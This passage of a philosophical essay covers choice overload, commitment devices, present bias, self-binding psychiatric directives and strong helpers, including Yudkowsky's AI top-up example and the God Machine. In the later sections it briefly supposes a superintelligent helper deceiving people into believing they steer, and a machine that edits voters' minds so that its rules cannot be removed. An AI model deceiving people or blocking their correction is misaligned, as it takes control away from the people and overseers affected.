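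### Having to answer for a refusal

An option can also make a person responsible for something that used to just happen. In Dworkin's example, once a woman can learn through prenatal testing whether her foetus has Down's syndrome, and can end the pregnancy, other people may hold her responsible whichever way she decides. They may also think she wanted what she chose, even if it was only the less bad of two options. According to Vanderbilt University, a January 2026 paper reports six experiments with more than 10,000 American adults, in which observers largely ignored the fact that a choice from a few options is weaker evidence of someone's preferences than a choice from many.

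The philosopher David Velleman applies this kind of reasoning to euthanasia in *Against the Right to Die*. He assumes that patients never make mistakes about whether they would be better off dead, so he isn't worried that they will choose wrongly. His argument begins with a dinner invitation. Until a man is invited, he can stay away by default, but afterwards he has to accept or refuse.

Velleman thinks that a right to die would have the same effect on staying alive. Nobody normally asks a sick man why he is still living. If his doctors offer him euthanasia, his survival starts to look like his decision, and people may expect him to justify it. The people closest to him may also be spending money on his care and exhausting themselves. Even if they say nothing, he can guess what they might be thinking. If he can't explain himself, he risks losing their respect and conversation, which may be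 most of what makes his life worth living. He could then rationally choose to die, even though he would have been best off without the option. Velleman compares this to duelling in a culture obsessed with honour, where a man may have good reason to fight only because he was free to refuse.

Asking the patient first whether he would like the option of euthanasia doesn't solve the problem, any more than asking someone whether he would like a dinner invitation. Velleman favours euthanasia in some cases, but he concludes that the law should at most permit doctors to offer it and should never require them to.

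Some patients do benefit from having the option to end their lives. Brittany Maynard, who had incurable brain cancer and ended her life under Oregon's law in 2014, wrote that having the choice gave her a sense of peace. Velleman accepts that some patients will welcome the option, but doubts that any rule could identify them in advance. How many patients the option would harm is an empirical question, and Stanners reports that the two sides are deadlocked over the data, with both accused of bias.

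Velleman's conclusion also depends on a moral premise. The right to refuse treatment already gives some patients a way to die, and may burden them just as much. He accepts that burden because people have a right not to be treated by force. He adds that if he believed in a moral right to end one's own life, he wouldn't consider arguments about consequences at all. Someone who believes in that right could accept all his claims about the burden and still reject his conclusion.

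Augmentation could create milder burdens of the same kind. If memory implants were safe and cheap, a clerk who forgot an appointment might have to explain why she didn't have an implant. Velleman distinguishes respecting a person's capacity to decide from trying to give her as many effective options as possible. An employer who offers the clerk an implant gives her another option, but may show little respect for her decision to do without it.

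### What the experiments on choice overload found

Psychologists have tested whether having many options discourages people from choosing or leaves them less satisfied. In the best-known experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery shop with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. More shoppers came to the table when it held 24, but only 3% of those who saw the large display bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the small one. In another experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their choice 5.5 out of 7, while those who chose from 6 rated theirs 6.3.

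Choice overload has not held up as a general rule. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with a total of 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means that more options did harm. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study in a German supermarket, with 504 shoppers compared with 249 in the original, and found no overload. Published studies tended to report more harm than unpublished ones, and earlier studies more than later ones.

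Real effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero, and the results varied more than chance would explain. People who already knew what they liked, or knew the products well, did better with more options. How hard the options are to compare also seems to matter. In one experiment with pencils, increasing the number of options from 6 to 30 made little difference to satisfaction when the pencils differed in one respect (−0.12), but reduced it considerably when they differed in six (0.81).

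Later work has concentrated on the conditions under which having more options does harm. A 2015 review by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman identifies four: a hard task, a complex set of options, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and the chooser's goal, since browsing is easier than having to buy. Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024), in *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, also link the drawbacks of choice to decisions that exceed people's mental resources, but report that having a choice brings better performance, more motivation and greater life satisfaction too. *How much choice is "good enough"?*, a chapter on the same conditions, favours sets of intermediate size but says that the ideal number depends on the person and the setting. Scheibehenne and colleagues did not find that harm increased steadily as the larger set grew, which is evidence against any fixed limit.

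Most of these experiments involved small purchases such as sweets and pens. Someone choosing her first brain implant would meet several of the conditions for overload, because she would be comparing unfamiliar products on many features without knowing what she wanted from them.

### Whether societies have too much choice

In *Do We Have Too Much Choice?*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues that even rich liberal societies should keep expanding people's options. His opponents hold that choice matters only up to some level, which well-off people have reached or will soon reach.

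Schmidt's main argument is that options, like money, are valuable because people can use them for purposes they can't yet name. People's tastes change, usually more than they expect. They also need to look around before they commit, and they learn from neighbours who live differently. He adds that anyone who had said in 1982, when Dworkin's essay came out, that people already had enough choice would look wrong today, because Europeans have since gained longer lives, higher incomes and more freedom to live as they like.

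On his view, options don't all count equally. A fiftieth brand of bottled water adds almost nothing, whereas affordable housing helps a person find work, make friends and raise children. Seebass, in *Freedom Without Choice?*, similarly argues that a television owner whose choice grows from 2 programmes to 80 isn't forty times freer if he doesn't care about the other 78.

Schmidt doesn't think Dworkin's examples threaten his case. A police officer may sometimes wish the rule of law were briefly suspended, but her country may still need more of it. When one option does damage, he would restrict that option rather than choice in general. Restricting cigarettes can even increase a person's freedom over her lifetime, since smoking kills up to half of smokers, who then lose their later choices. He also doubts that we can learn much about longer periods from experiments on a single purchase, since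 a shopper who spends an afternoon finding the right jeans can buy the same style for years.

His positive evidence is weaker. He cites an analysis of 56 countries, which found that people who felt they had more free choice were also happier. But the analysis measured perceived choice, and happy people may feel more in control because they are happy, much as the students steering a dot felt more in control when they did well.

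Schmidt also suggests that people who find choosing a burden could have the further option of letting an expert choose for them. This would help the shopper with a hundred shirts but not Velleman's patient, whose family could ask him to explain why he left the decision to a doctor. Both philosophers can still be right, because Schmidt defends choice as a goal for whole societies and Velleman objects to one particular offer.

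### Signs that a new option is doing harm

A person can coherently wish that an offer had never come. As Velleman points out, someone can prefer accepting an invitation to refusing it and still wish that nobody had sent it. The wish is a stronger sign of harm if she would pay to be rid of the option or makes an effort to keep it out of sight.

Other signs help identify the cause. If she keeps comparing options long after the differences between them can matter, she is putting more effort into the choice than it is worth. If she repeatedly takes the new option and regrets it, she is making mistakes or giving in to temptation. If she never takes it but enjoys her old choice less, she may be in the position of the player who can see the corridor. She can deal with many of these problems herself by setting a time limit, getting advice or putting the option out of reach.

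Problems caused by other people are harder for her to fix alone. They may start asking why she hasn't used the option, or making demands they couldn't have made before. A private decision never to use it won't stop them, because they are responding to what they think she *can* do. The cashier is protected only if robbers believe he can't open the safe. She should be more careful when somebody else proposes to take away one of her options, since in the simulated games Benjamin gained from Abdullah losing an option more often than Abdullah did.

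## Binding oneself in advance

Removing an option can also help a person get what they want. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to add rope if he begs for release. Because he can't steer the ship toward them, he can hear the song and still get home.

Abdullah gained from losing his steering wheel because Benjamin reacted to it, whereas Ulysses tied himself up to control his own behaviour. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) excludes strategic moves like Abdullah's from its definition of a commitment device. Under that definition, a person must restrict her options mainly to help herself carry out a plan she might otherwise abandon. Because her motive matters, a year's gym membership is a commitment device if she buys it to make herself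 go, but not if she buys it because it costs less per visit. Hard devices impose real costs, such as lost interest on savings, while soft ones, such as a savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation", have only psychological effects.

In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling suggests that people manage themselves much as they manage others. A parent puts mittens on a child who scratches in her sleep, and an adult with hives can do the same to himself. As a boy, Schelling saw a film about an Antarctic expedition and resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made that decision at bedtime, when he was warm. He woke in the night too cold to fetch the blanket and swore to put it back the next day, but at the next bedtime he was warm again and made the same decision.

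### Ropes or resolutions

The social theorist Jon Elster developed a theory of this kind of binding. Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* explains it with an updated Ulysses, an office worker who has to pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home to Penelope. At the office he prefers to go home, but he expects to prefer a beer when his friends call out to him. Elster holds that people choose whatever they prefer at the time, so just deciding to go home won't help. Ulysses has to do something beforehand that removes the option of stopping for a beer and is easier than walking past the bar, such as taking another road.

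Verbeek replies that a resolution can be enough. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that people make plans because they have limited time and information and tend to judge badly in a hurry. Plans help only if people don't keep reconsidering them. When Ulysses decides at the office, he already knows that his friends will call and that his preference will change. He decides early because he doesn't trust the judgement he would make outside the bar. He learns nothing new when he gets there, so he has no reason to reconsider, and walking past is rational even though he would now rather go in. If he hadn't expected his friends to be there, he would still have some reason to keep walking, because he would have to decide on the spot and might well get it wrong.

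If deciding to do something gives a person a reason to do it, she could apparently make a foolish act reasonable just by deciding on it. Critics call this bootstrapping. Verbeek accepts that decisions create reasons, and gives an example where this seems harmless. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Jane and Peter. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Jane if it lands tails. When it does, fairness requires her to give it to Jane, though it would have required her to give it to Peter if she had assigned tails to him.

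The example shows that a decision can break a tie, but not that it can outweigh a strong preference. Ulysses can rely on a more modest idea from the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who compares an earlier decision to a doctor's advice. On this view, Ulysses should follow his earlier decision as long as he was better placed to judge when he made it.

On Verbeek's account, someone who expects her judgement to be clouded should make a resolution and keep it. If she doubts she will be able to keep it, she should use an external constraint, such as ropes. If she expects her values to change for good reason, she should do neither. For example, Mark, who is eleven, finds girls disgusting but has noticed that older boys don't. He would be silly to take a vow of chastity, because what is good for him at sixteen may really be different. But following this advice requires people to predict their own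 behaviour, which they often do badly.

### How present bias defeats a plan

Economists often explain broken resolutions by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the standard model, a person values her prospects on day *t* as

$$U_t = c_t + \beta\,(c_{t+1} + c_{t+2} + \dots)$$

where *c* is what she gains or loses on each day. If β is 1, she treats all days alike. If β is 0.5, everything after today counts half.

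Suppose a woman with a β of 0.5 plans to fill in a tax form on Tuesday and receive a refund on Wednesday. Before discounting, the work is worth −6 to her and the refund 10. On Monday both lie in the future, so she halves both, and the plan is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2. On Tuesday she halves only the refund, and the plan is worth −6 + 5 = −1. She puts the form away, even though she has learned nothing new about it or the refund.

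On Monday she could have arranged to lose something on Tuesday if she didn't finish. Any immediate penalty above 1 would have been enough. With a penalty of 1.1, she would have filled in the form, avoided the penalty, and ended up 4 better off, counting both days equally.

To choose the right penalty, however, she has to know her own β. If she thinks it is 0.55, she expects the form to be worth −6 + 5.5 = −0.5 to her on Tuesday and sets a penalty of 0.6. On Tuesday, doing the form is actually worth −1 to her and skipping it is worth −0.6, so she skips it and incurs the penalty.

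| What she thinks her β is | Penalty she sets | What happens on Tuesday | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (correct) | 1.1 | Fills in the form | +4 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | Skips it and pays | −0.6 |
| 0.65 | None, since she expects to do it | Skips it | 0 |

A woman who slightly underestimates her problem therefore does worse than one who doesn't see it at all. She could avoid the mistake by setting an enormous penalty, but then she might incur it through bad luck. If she has a 10% chance of being too ill to work on Tuesday, she would lose an average of 5 to a penalty of 50, more than the 3.6 she can expect to gain from the form.

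### Savers who chose their own penalties

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) develops a model of this kind and compares it with the results of a field experiment in the southern Philippines. The 913 participants, nearly all women, lived near two branches of a rural bank and had a large expense coming up, such as school fees. Marketers helped them draw up savings plans and offered everyone an ordinary account. They also offered a random half of the participants an account with fixed instalments, usually weekly. Clients who fell three instalments behind lost a penalty to charity. They chose the size of the penalty themselves, but it had to be at least 150 or 250 pesos, about a day's wage. Another quarter of the participants were instead offered an account that locked their savings until they reached a chosen date or amount.

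On average, the offers increased savings. By their goal dates, people in the control group had saved 27 pesos at the bank. People offered a locked account had saved 148 pesos more than the control group, and those offered instalments had saved 429 pesos more than the control group.

The averages obscure how differently clients fared. Only 114 people took the instalment account, of whom 51 completed their plans and 63 (55%) defaulted. Of those who defaulted, 35 stopped right after the opening deposit and 31 lost everything they had put in.

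Bad luck can't explain most of the defaults. Each week, emergencies such as illness or a lost job struck roughly 3% of the people surveyed, but 31% of clients gave up immediately. Weak penalties are a better explanation, since 80% of clients had picked the smallest one allowed. Family conflict probably mattered too, because women with less say over the household budget defaulted more often.

John also tried to measure self-knowledge. John used people's choices between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later to identify who was present-biased, and asked about ten free restaurant evenings to gauge how tempted they felt to use them sooner than they thought ideal. Present-biased people who reported strong temptation were less likely to take the instalment account, and those who took it chose higher penalties. Those who reported little temptation were more likely to sign up and then default,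 much like the woman who thinks her β is 0.55. However, the findings on penalties come from only 109 clients, and the two measures were unrelated across the sample, so they may not capture present bias and awareness of it well.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) studies which people choose to bind themselves. In John's trial, signing up was not a reliable sign that someone knew she needed to be bound. Among present-biased people, those less aware of temptation were more likely to sign up. Some of them seem to have learned from the experience. When the bank offered a second round, 71% of defaulters declined, compared with 35% of those who had succeeded.

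Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin had already tested a locked account in the Philippines, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). According to John, it raised savings by 81% on average, but half the clients never made another deposit after opening it. Of the 62 who locked their money until they had saved a target amount, six reached it within a year. In another trial, Filipino smokers could stake their savings on passing a nicotine test after six months. The offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, but 66% of those who signed up failed the test and lost their money. Some of them may still have benefited by smoking less in the meantime.

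### Which self should decide

A penalty that doesn't work is a mistake by the person's own standards. A commitment that works while the person protests is harder to judge. Schelling admits that he can't always tell which self to support. A man who is dieting for his heart and stuffs himself at midnight seems to need more self-control. But when someone who is starving herself out of vanity gives in for an evening and has a good dinner with friends, many people would side with the self that broke the diet.

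Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner, Rachel, about to start a ten-mile training session, who promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. The contract could make her run the whole way and still leave her worse off. When she signs it, she may have forgotten how much running hurts. During the run she knows exactly how much it hurts, but she may be giving the pain too much weight. An observer who knows only that she signed and later wanted to walk can't tell whether her judgment was better before the run or during it.

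### Patients who ask doctors to overrule them

In a self-binding directive, a patient who is well asks doctors to treat her during a future episode of mental illness even if she refuses at the time. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). The law in England and Wales does not provide for them.

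Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that a British charity sent to its mailing list. Of the 932 people with the disorder who took part, 77% were in favour of such directives. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons in their own words, 82% were in favour, and nearly nine in ten of those supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. One person, who already gives staff permission to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

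Twelve per cent of the 565 respondents opposed such directives. About half of these raised practical problems, such as changing one's mind and forgetting to update the document. Two in five said their thinking when ill was still valid, and the same proportion saw a threat to their rights or dignity. One respondent described mania as a happy and productive state, far less destructive than depression, and expected that a psychiatrist would press for a directive covering both. The objection is serious because a directive written under that pressure would bind the patient to the psychiatrist's values.

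The survey is weak evidence of what patients in general want. Only 5.6% of the mailing list replied, including carers, and the question began with the claim that some people think such a statement is a good idea. But many supporters knew what they were endorsing, since doctors had previously detained 36% of them, compared with 25% of opponents.

Evidence from actual use is only starting to appear. Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, published what they describe as the first case report. "Jessica", a mother in her fifties with bipolar disorder, was about to start a new job and feared losing it if she had another manic episode. She knew that when manic she tends to stop taking a calming drug because it makes her gain weight. Her directive set out when she would want doctors to assess her for compulsory admission, and which changes in her speech and behaviour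 show that she can no longer make treatment decisions. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that her experience supports using directives to increase autonomy. It is one case, and they chose it partly because she was keen to tell her story.

They also summarise a review of 50 articles, in which the most common dispute was whether directives increase or reduce autonomy. Critics say that a directive gives psychiatrists more power to override what a patient is telling them now. They also worry that doctors will misjudge a patient's capacity and intervene while she can still decide for herself. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and wants to abolish involuntary treatment altogether, although it supports advance planning.

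Most of the patients whom Gergel and colleagues studied seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after a clear loss of the ability to decide. The case for directives is strong in that situation, because no competent later self is there to object, but it is much weaker when a patient with mania can still weigh up treatment.

### Drugs against love, and promises

Long (2025), in *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, considers a later self who is perfectly competent. Someone who has left her partner takes a hypothetical drug to dampen her love for that partner alone, so that she won't go back. The drug would stop her longing from arising at all. Disulfiram, by contrast, makes an alcoholic feel ill if he drinks but doesn't remove his craving, and Ulysses still longs for the Sirens while he is tied to the mast.

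Long defends this kind of binding against the philosopher Dan Brock, who called it a "tyranny of the present" because autonomy includes the freedom to revise one's plans. Long answers that someone who keeps giving in to temptation isn't in control of her life either, and that she chooses the remedy herself. He adds that nearly every choice closes off later ones, as when a shy man misses his chance to ask someone out. This second reply is weak, because the person who takes the drug intends to defeat her future wishes and the shy man doesn't.

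The other objection comes from John Stuart Mill, who distrusted irrevocable decisions about one's interests in the distant future because people make them before they have the relevant experience. The woman who misses her former partner knows everything she knew when she left, and also how lonely she is without him. Long replies that people give too much weight to recent feelings, so knowing more doesn't guarantee she will judge better.

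But Long accepts that recent feelings can also distort the decision to bind oneself. In his example, Brett has a good relationship with Tiffany until she does something hurtful but forgivable. He leaves her in anger and immediately takes the drug, which makes permanent a decision he would reject after calm reflection. Long borrows a similar case from Elster about covenant marriage, which is harder to enter and to leave than ordinary marriage. An infatuated couple may choose it and so obstruct a later, wiser decision to divorce. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003), an essay on the ambiguities of precommitment, discusses the traditional view of it as a cool self restraining a hot one.

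Brett's drug also hides his mistake, because it removes the longing that could have shown him and others that he was wrong to leave. When Ulysses strains at the ropes, by contrast, the crew can at least see what he now wants. Long suggests that a doctor or a specially trained counsellor should control access to such drugs and help people work out what they value before they take one.

Promises raise the same question in everyday life. Many theorists say that the power to make binding promises increases autonomy, because it lets people decide what they owe to others. The legal scholar Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, thinks these theorists overlook that people who keep thinking will keep revising their values, and that a promise makes them act on old values instead of new ones. She regards revising one's values as a valuable part of being an agent.

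Dori Kimel, another legal theorist, argues that the cost is bearable. People can promise only to try, and friends ought to release each other from promises that turn out badly. Bagchi answers that someone who has no doubts won't think to hedge, and that a promise to collect a friend from the airport "unless I come to decide that you are not worth the trouble" is no promise at all. In her view, people who prize stability can make many promises and others can make few. But contract law serves everyone, so it should leave more room for changes of mind. (Such room matters most where a contract concerns someone's body, as when a patient has agreed to give up an implant.)

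Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it even after her values change, because other people may have relied on it. Nobody relies on a private diet or savings plan in that way, so she has little reason to keep to one if her values have changed and not just her mood.

### Strength, exits and expiry

Someone who sets her own penalty should set it well above what she thinks she needs. If the woman with the tax form expects a shortfall of 0.5 and sets a penalty of 1.5, she will do the form even if she has misjudged herself. Even with a 10% chance of illness, the larger penalty adds little to her expected loss. John points to a study of data-entry workers who accepted contracts that halved their pay on days when they missed a target. The workers chose cautious targets and met them 97% of the time.

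A penalty that grows with the size of the lapse is more forgiving than one that applies all at once. John's example is a circle of health-conscious friends, whose disapproval grows with each cigarette. A smoker who underestimates her craving will still smoke less in their company than she otherwise would. Removing an option avoids penalties, but it may not achieve much. A locked account stops people from withdrawing money but doesn't make them deposit any, and 79% of the clients who had one in John's trial never made a second deposit.

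The rule should also be hard to argue with. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal. This worked well until he began debating what counted as evening on a westward flight, and eating token sandwiches as his evening meal before driving home from the ski slopes. He thinks a limit of zero is easier to enforce.

A commitment needs exits for events its owner couldn't foresee, but those exits needn't be easy to use on impulse. Both special accounts in John's trial let clients withdraw without penalty after a death in the family, a medical emergency, a natural disaster or a move out of the area. Nobody used these exits in six months, so they didn't become loopholes. A delay can serve the same purpose. Schelling describes people who may smoke whenever they like if they give themselves a few hours' notice. They seldom give notice, and when they do, they almost always cancel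 it before the time is up.

Delay is also useful at the start. In John's trial, the marketers returned a week after sign-up to collect the first deposit, and 45 of the 159 people who had signed up for instalments never paid it. A week's wait might have saved Brett too.

Finally, a commitment should have an end date. Clients who locked their savings until a set date got their money back on that date, however little they had saved. Those who locked their savings until they reached a set amount had no such guarantee. Only 2 of 39 reached their target, and the rest could have lost their savings to the bank's fees on dormant accounts. A patient can likewise put an expiry date on her directive, so that it lapses unless she renews it while she is well.

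## Whether the person still steers when the help is strong

A locked savings account takes away some of a person's choices so that she gets what she planned. Strong help can do the reverse, leaving her free to choose while her choices stop affecting what happens. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Free to Optimize*. A very powerful AI predicts that a woman will make $999,750 if it leaves her alone. Its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250, and she earns the rest as she would have anyway. It is unclear how much of the million she achieved herself.

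### Two ways to count the same $250

One answer is 99.975%, since the AI contributed only $250. The other is 0%, because if she had done nothing all year, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole million. An outcome counterfactually depends on a choice if a different choice would have changed the outcome, and on the second view her total didn't depend on her choices in this way.

Defenders of the first view can reasonably reply that the AI hands over the $250 and leaves, so if she then stops working, she ends up with $250. The two sides disagree because the first holds the gift fixed when imagining her acting differently, while the second lets it vary with her decision, since the AI set the amount by predicting what she would do.

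Yudkowsky connects this to Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, even though its contents are already fixed, because he treats the prediction as depending on his decision. Someone who would take both boxes will probably find the first view of the $250 more natural.

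If the AI gives only one gift, it is hard to choose between the views. But if it comes back every year, the second view is more useful to the woman. When she is deciding whether to take next year off, she needs to know that the AI will respond by making up the difference.

On the second view, the AI can give her more money and yet interfere less. Suppose it gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does, and she earns her $999,750 on top. It has given her 4,000 times as much as before but interfered less, because every dollar she earned was a dollar she wouldn't otherwise have had. If instead the AI gave her the million because it wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750, and would have given more had she earned less, her total was as fixed as before.

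A helper's reasoning can matter even when the money is the same. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't mind who cured cancer as long as somebody did, but he does mind whether he made his own fortune. One reader suggested a simpler account, that the AI's reasoning matters only because it determines what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. This seems right, and it means she can investigate the help by changing her own behaviour, without knowing how the AI reasons.

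### Empowerment

Researchers who design artificial agents have a measure that captures much of this. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information (the measure applied earlier to the two flats) that an agent's actions could have with the states that follow. It indicates how much an observer could learn about what the agent did by seeing what happened next. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) credits the idea to Klyubin and colleagues, who published it in 2005. In symbols,

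$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

where *s* is the agent's present situation, *A* is the action, *S′* is the later state, and the maximum covers every way of dividing the agent's choices among the available actions. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) presents the measure as an attempt to find something common to drives as different as saving money, staying healthy and becoming the leader of a gang.

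When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose the woman can earn nothing, $250,000, $500,000 or $750,000, depending only on how hard she works.

| Help | Totals she could end up with | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0, $250,000, $500,000 or $750,000 | 2 bits |
| Flat gift of $1 million | $1 million, $1.25 million, $1.5 million or $1.75 million | 2 bits |
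| Top-up to a minimum of $500,000 | $500,000 or $750,000 | 1 bit |
| Top-up to $1 million | $1 million | 0 bits |

The flat gift doesn't reduce her empowerment, while the top-up to $1 million reduces it to zero. But both results depend on the helper responding to what she does. If the gift stays fixed while she changes her mind, as the first view of the $250 requires, she has 2 bits of empowerment even with the top-up. We therefore can't use this measure to decide between the two views, because we have to choose one before calculating.

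Empowerment also doesn't measure how good the outcomes are. A woman who could end up with $1, $2, $3 or $4 would have 2 bits of empowerment. She would still have 2 bits if her helper paid her less the harder she worked, because each level of effort would lead to a different total. If the helper tossed a coin to decide whether to raise her total to $1 million, she would have 1 bit, the same as with the guaranteed minimum, though the two arrangements expose her to very different risks.

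The score also depends on what counts as an outcome. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the woman still decides a great deal when the AI tops her up, because she can get rich with or without working. If the outcome includes how she spent the year, she still has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits, with the top-up. That seems a fair result for someone who loves her work, but it matters little to someone who works only for the money.

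Two other features of empowerment limit its use as a measure of self-government. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that empowerment depends on the agent's situation and available actions, so a woman who stays in bed all year has as much of it as one with the same options who works. Influence also counts only if the agent can observe it, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), so a donor who saves a stranger's life and never hears about it gains no empowerment from doing so. A helper that tried to maximise a person's empowerment could also become a nuisance, since it would have a reason to talk her out of commitments such as locked savings accounts and marriage.

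### Trusted help and stable rules

Yudkowsky warns that strong help can cut the link between what a person chooses and what she gets, and that she can come to trust it so much that she stops trying. Human helpers seldom cut the link completely, because they can't foresee enough to steer every part of someone else's life, but they can make effort seem pointless. He gives the example of children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds, some of whom never become strong because their remaining reasons to work are too weak.

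A trust fund is a flat gift, because it pays the heir the same amount whatever she does. If she earns $50,000, she is $50,000 richer, so her empowerment is intact, but she may still not bother to work. Flat gifts keep help from reducing the effect of her actions, but they can further weaken her motivation to act.

A helper might hide how reliable its help is by threatening not to rescue people and then rescuing them anyway. Yudkowsky remarks that this didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank. A superintelligent helper might deceive people successfully, but they would only believe they were steering. Yudkowsky is also wary of altering people so that they keep trying no matter how safe they feel, and would rather change their surroundings first.

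Yudkowsky's proposed remedy comes from law. Courts follow precedent, he explains, to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans knowing how a court will treat them. Gravity is useful for a similar reason. It has no exceptions, so instead of praying for one, engineers have learned to build aeroplanes that stay up. The least harmful help he can think of is therefore a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own ends, where no powerful being intervenes case by case.

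One reader compared this to welfare, where he would rather have fixed rules about who gets how much than an official who decides what each person deserves or tries to improve people. Another feared that rules devised by a superior mind would be too strange for people to use. Yudkowsky answered that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. He admitted that modern legal systems don't meet this standard, since nobody can know all the regulations.

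Besides being stable and simple, the rules have to let people's results vary with what they do. "Everyone ends the year with $1 million" is a stable and simple rule, but it leaves everyone with 0 bits because nothing they do changes the result. With a guaranteed minimum, results can vary only above that minimum. That may still be well worth accepting, since few people value being able to end up with nothing.

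### The God Machine

Some interventions restrict a person's choices to protect other people. *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, by the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012), imagines a computer that watches every human mind. Their *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) describes how it works. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, rape or torture, or has just decided to, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea within nanoseconds, without his noticing. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and think only something worse can justify it.

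If a man has 1,024 courses of action, each with a different result, and the machine rules out 24 of them, his empowerment falls only from 10 bits to 9.97.

The bioethicist John Harris thinks the person's loss matters far more than this suggests. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, had already argued against such schemes in general, starting from a line in *Paradise Lost* in which God describes man as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". People often know what is good without doing it, and Harris thinks freedom lies in that gap between knowing and doing. He argues that someone who can't do wrong doesn't choose to do right, and that there is no virtue in doing what one must.

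Persson and Savulescu answer with an example based on Frankfurt's work. A mechanism in a man's brain would force him to decide rightly if he began to decide wrongly. He weighs the reasons and decides rightly on his own, so the mechanism never operates. He seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else who decided for the same reasons. Similarly, they say that someone who stays in a room because he likes it there, and never checks whether the door is locked, stays freely even if it is.

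Harris replied with examples of his own in *Moral Blindness* (2016). In one, a government secretly cancels a woman's passport, and she never tries to travel. In another, a dying patient hoards painkillers in case he wants to end his life, and the God Machine swaps them for sugar pills. He dies without trying to take them. Harris thinks both people have lost a freedom, although neither finds out.

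Persson and Savulescu show that a person can act freely when he had no alternative, and Harris shows that people can lose an alternative worth having without noticing. But the ability to torture a child isn't worth having in the way a passport is. Persson and Savulescu argue that any good in being free to do such things is tiny compared with the harm to victims. They also reject Harris's complaint that nobody could learn from moral mistakes any more, because people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as cheating on their taxes.

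Danaher (2018), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, offers a reason for siding with them. He is responding to Michael Hauskeller, who defends moral freedom with a thought experiment about "Little Alex", the delinquent in *A Clockwork Orange* whom doctors condition to feel sick at the thought of violence. Danaher argues that moral freedom probably isn't good in itself. He calls it an "axiological catalyst" because it changes the value of other things. For instance, choosing freely makes a kind act better and a murder worse. If he is right, the freedom to murder isn't worth protecting for its own sake. Harris could answer that this freedom makes restraint more valuable. That is plausible for a man who longs to kill his brother and doesn't, but most people never have to restrain themselves from murder.

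Danaher also argues that moral enhancement need not undermine moral freedom. That claim is easier to accept for a drug that strengthens sympathy than for the God Machine, which would block wrong decisions. Persson and Savulescu themselves don't count such a mechanism as moral enhancement, because it doesn't make anyone more motivated to do right.

The hardest case for them is the man whom the machine actually stops from killing. Wolf's swimmer couldn't abandon the drowning child because she understood why the child needed her. The would-be killer has no such understanding. The machine has replaced his decision, much as a brainwasher might, so at that moment he isn't governing himself. Saving his intended victim is a very good reason to override his autonomy, but it doesn't show that he kept it.

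Robert Sparrow raises a different objection in *Better living through chemistry* (2014). He borrows Philip Pettit's idea that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to dominate her, even if they rarely use it. On this view, the machine could make people unfree even if it intervened only when they chose to act immorally. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of acts it prevents. But they would keep some acts, such as killing innocent people, on the list permanently, and the machine would change the members' minds if they were about to vote to remove one. This safeguard makes the problem of domination worse, since nobody could correct a mistake in the permanent entries.

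A short, public and permanent list of impossible acts would be close to the stable rules that Yudkowsky recommends if the machine didn't enforce it by editing minds. If guns instead failed to fire at innocent people, many of the same victims would survive, and the man who pulled the trigger would know what he had tried to do.

### What people feel when a machine helps

Nobody would feel the God Machine at work. Experiments with simpler machines suggest that people misjudge their own control in both directions.

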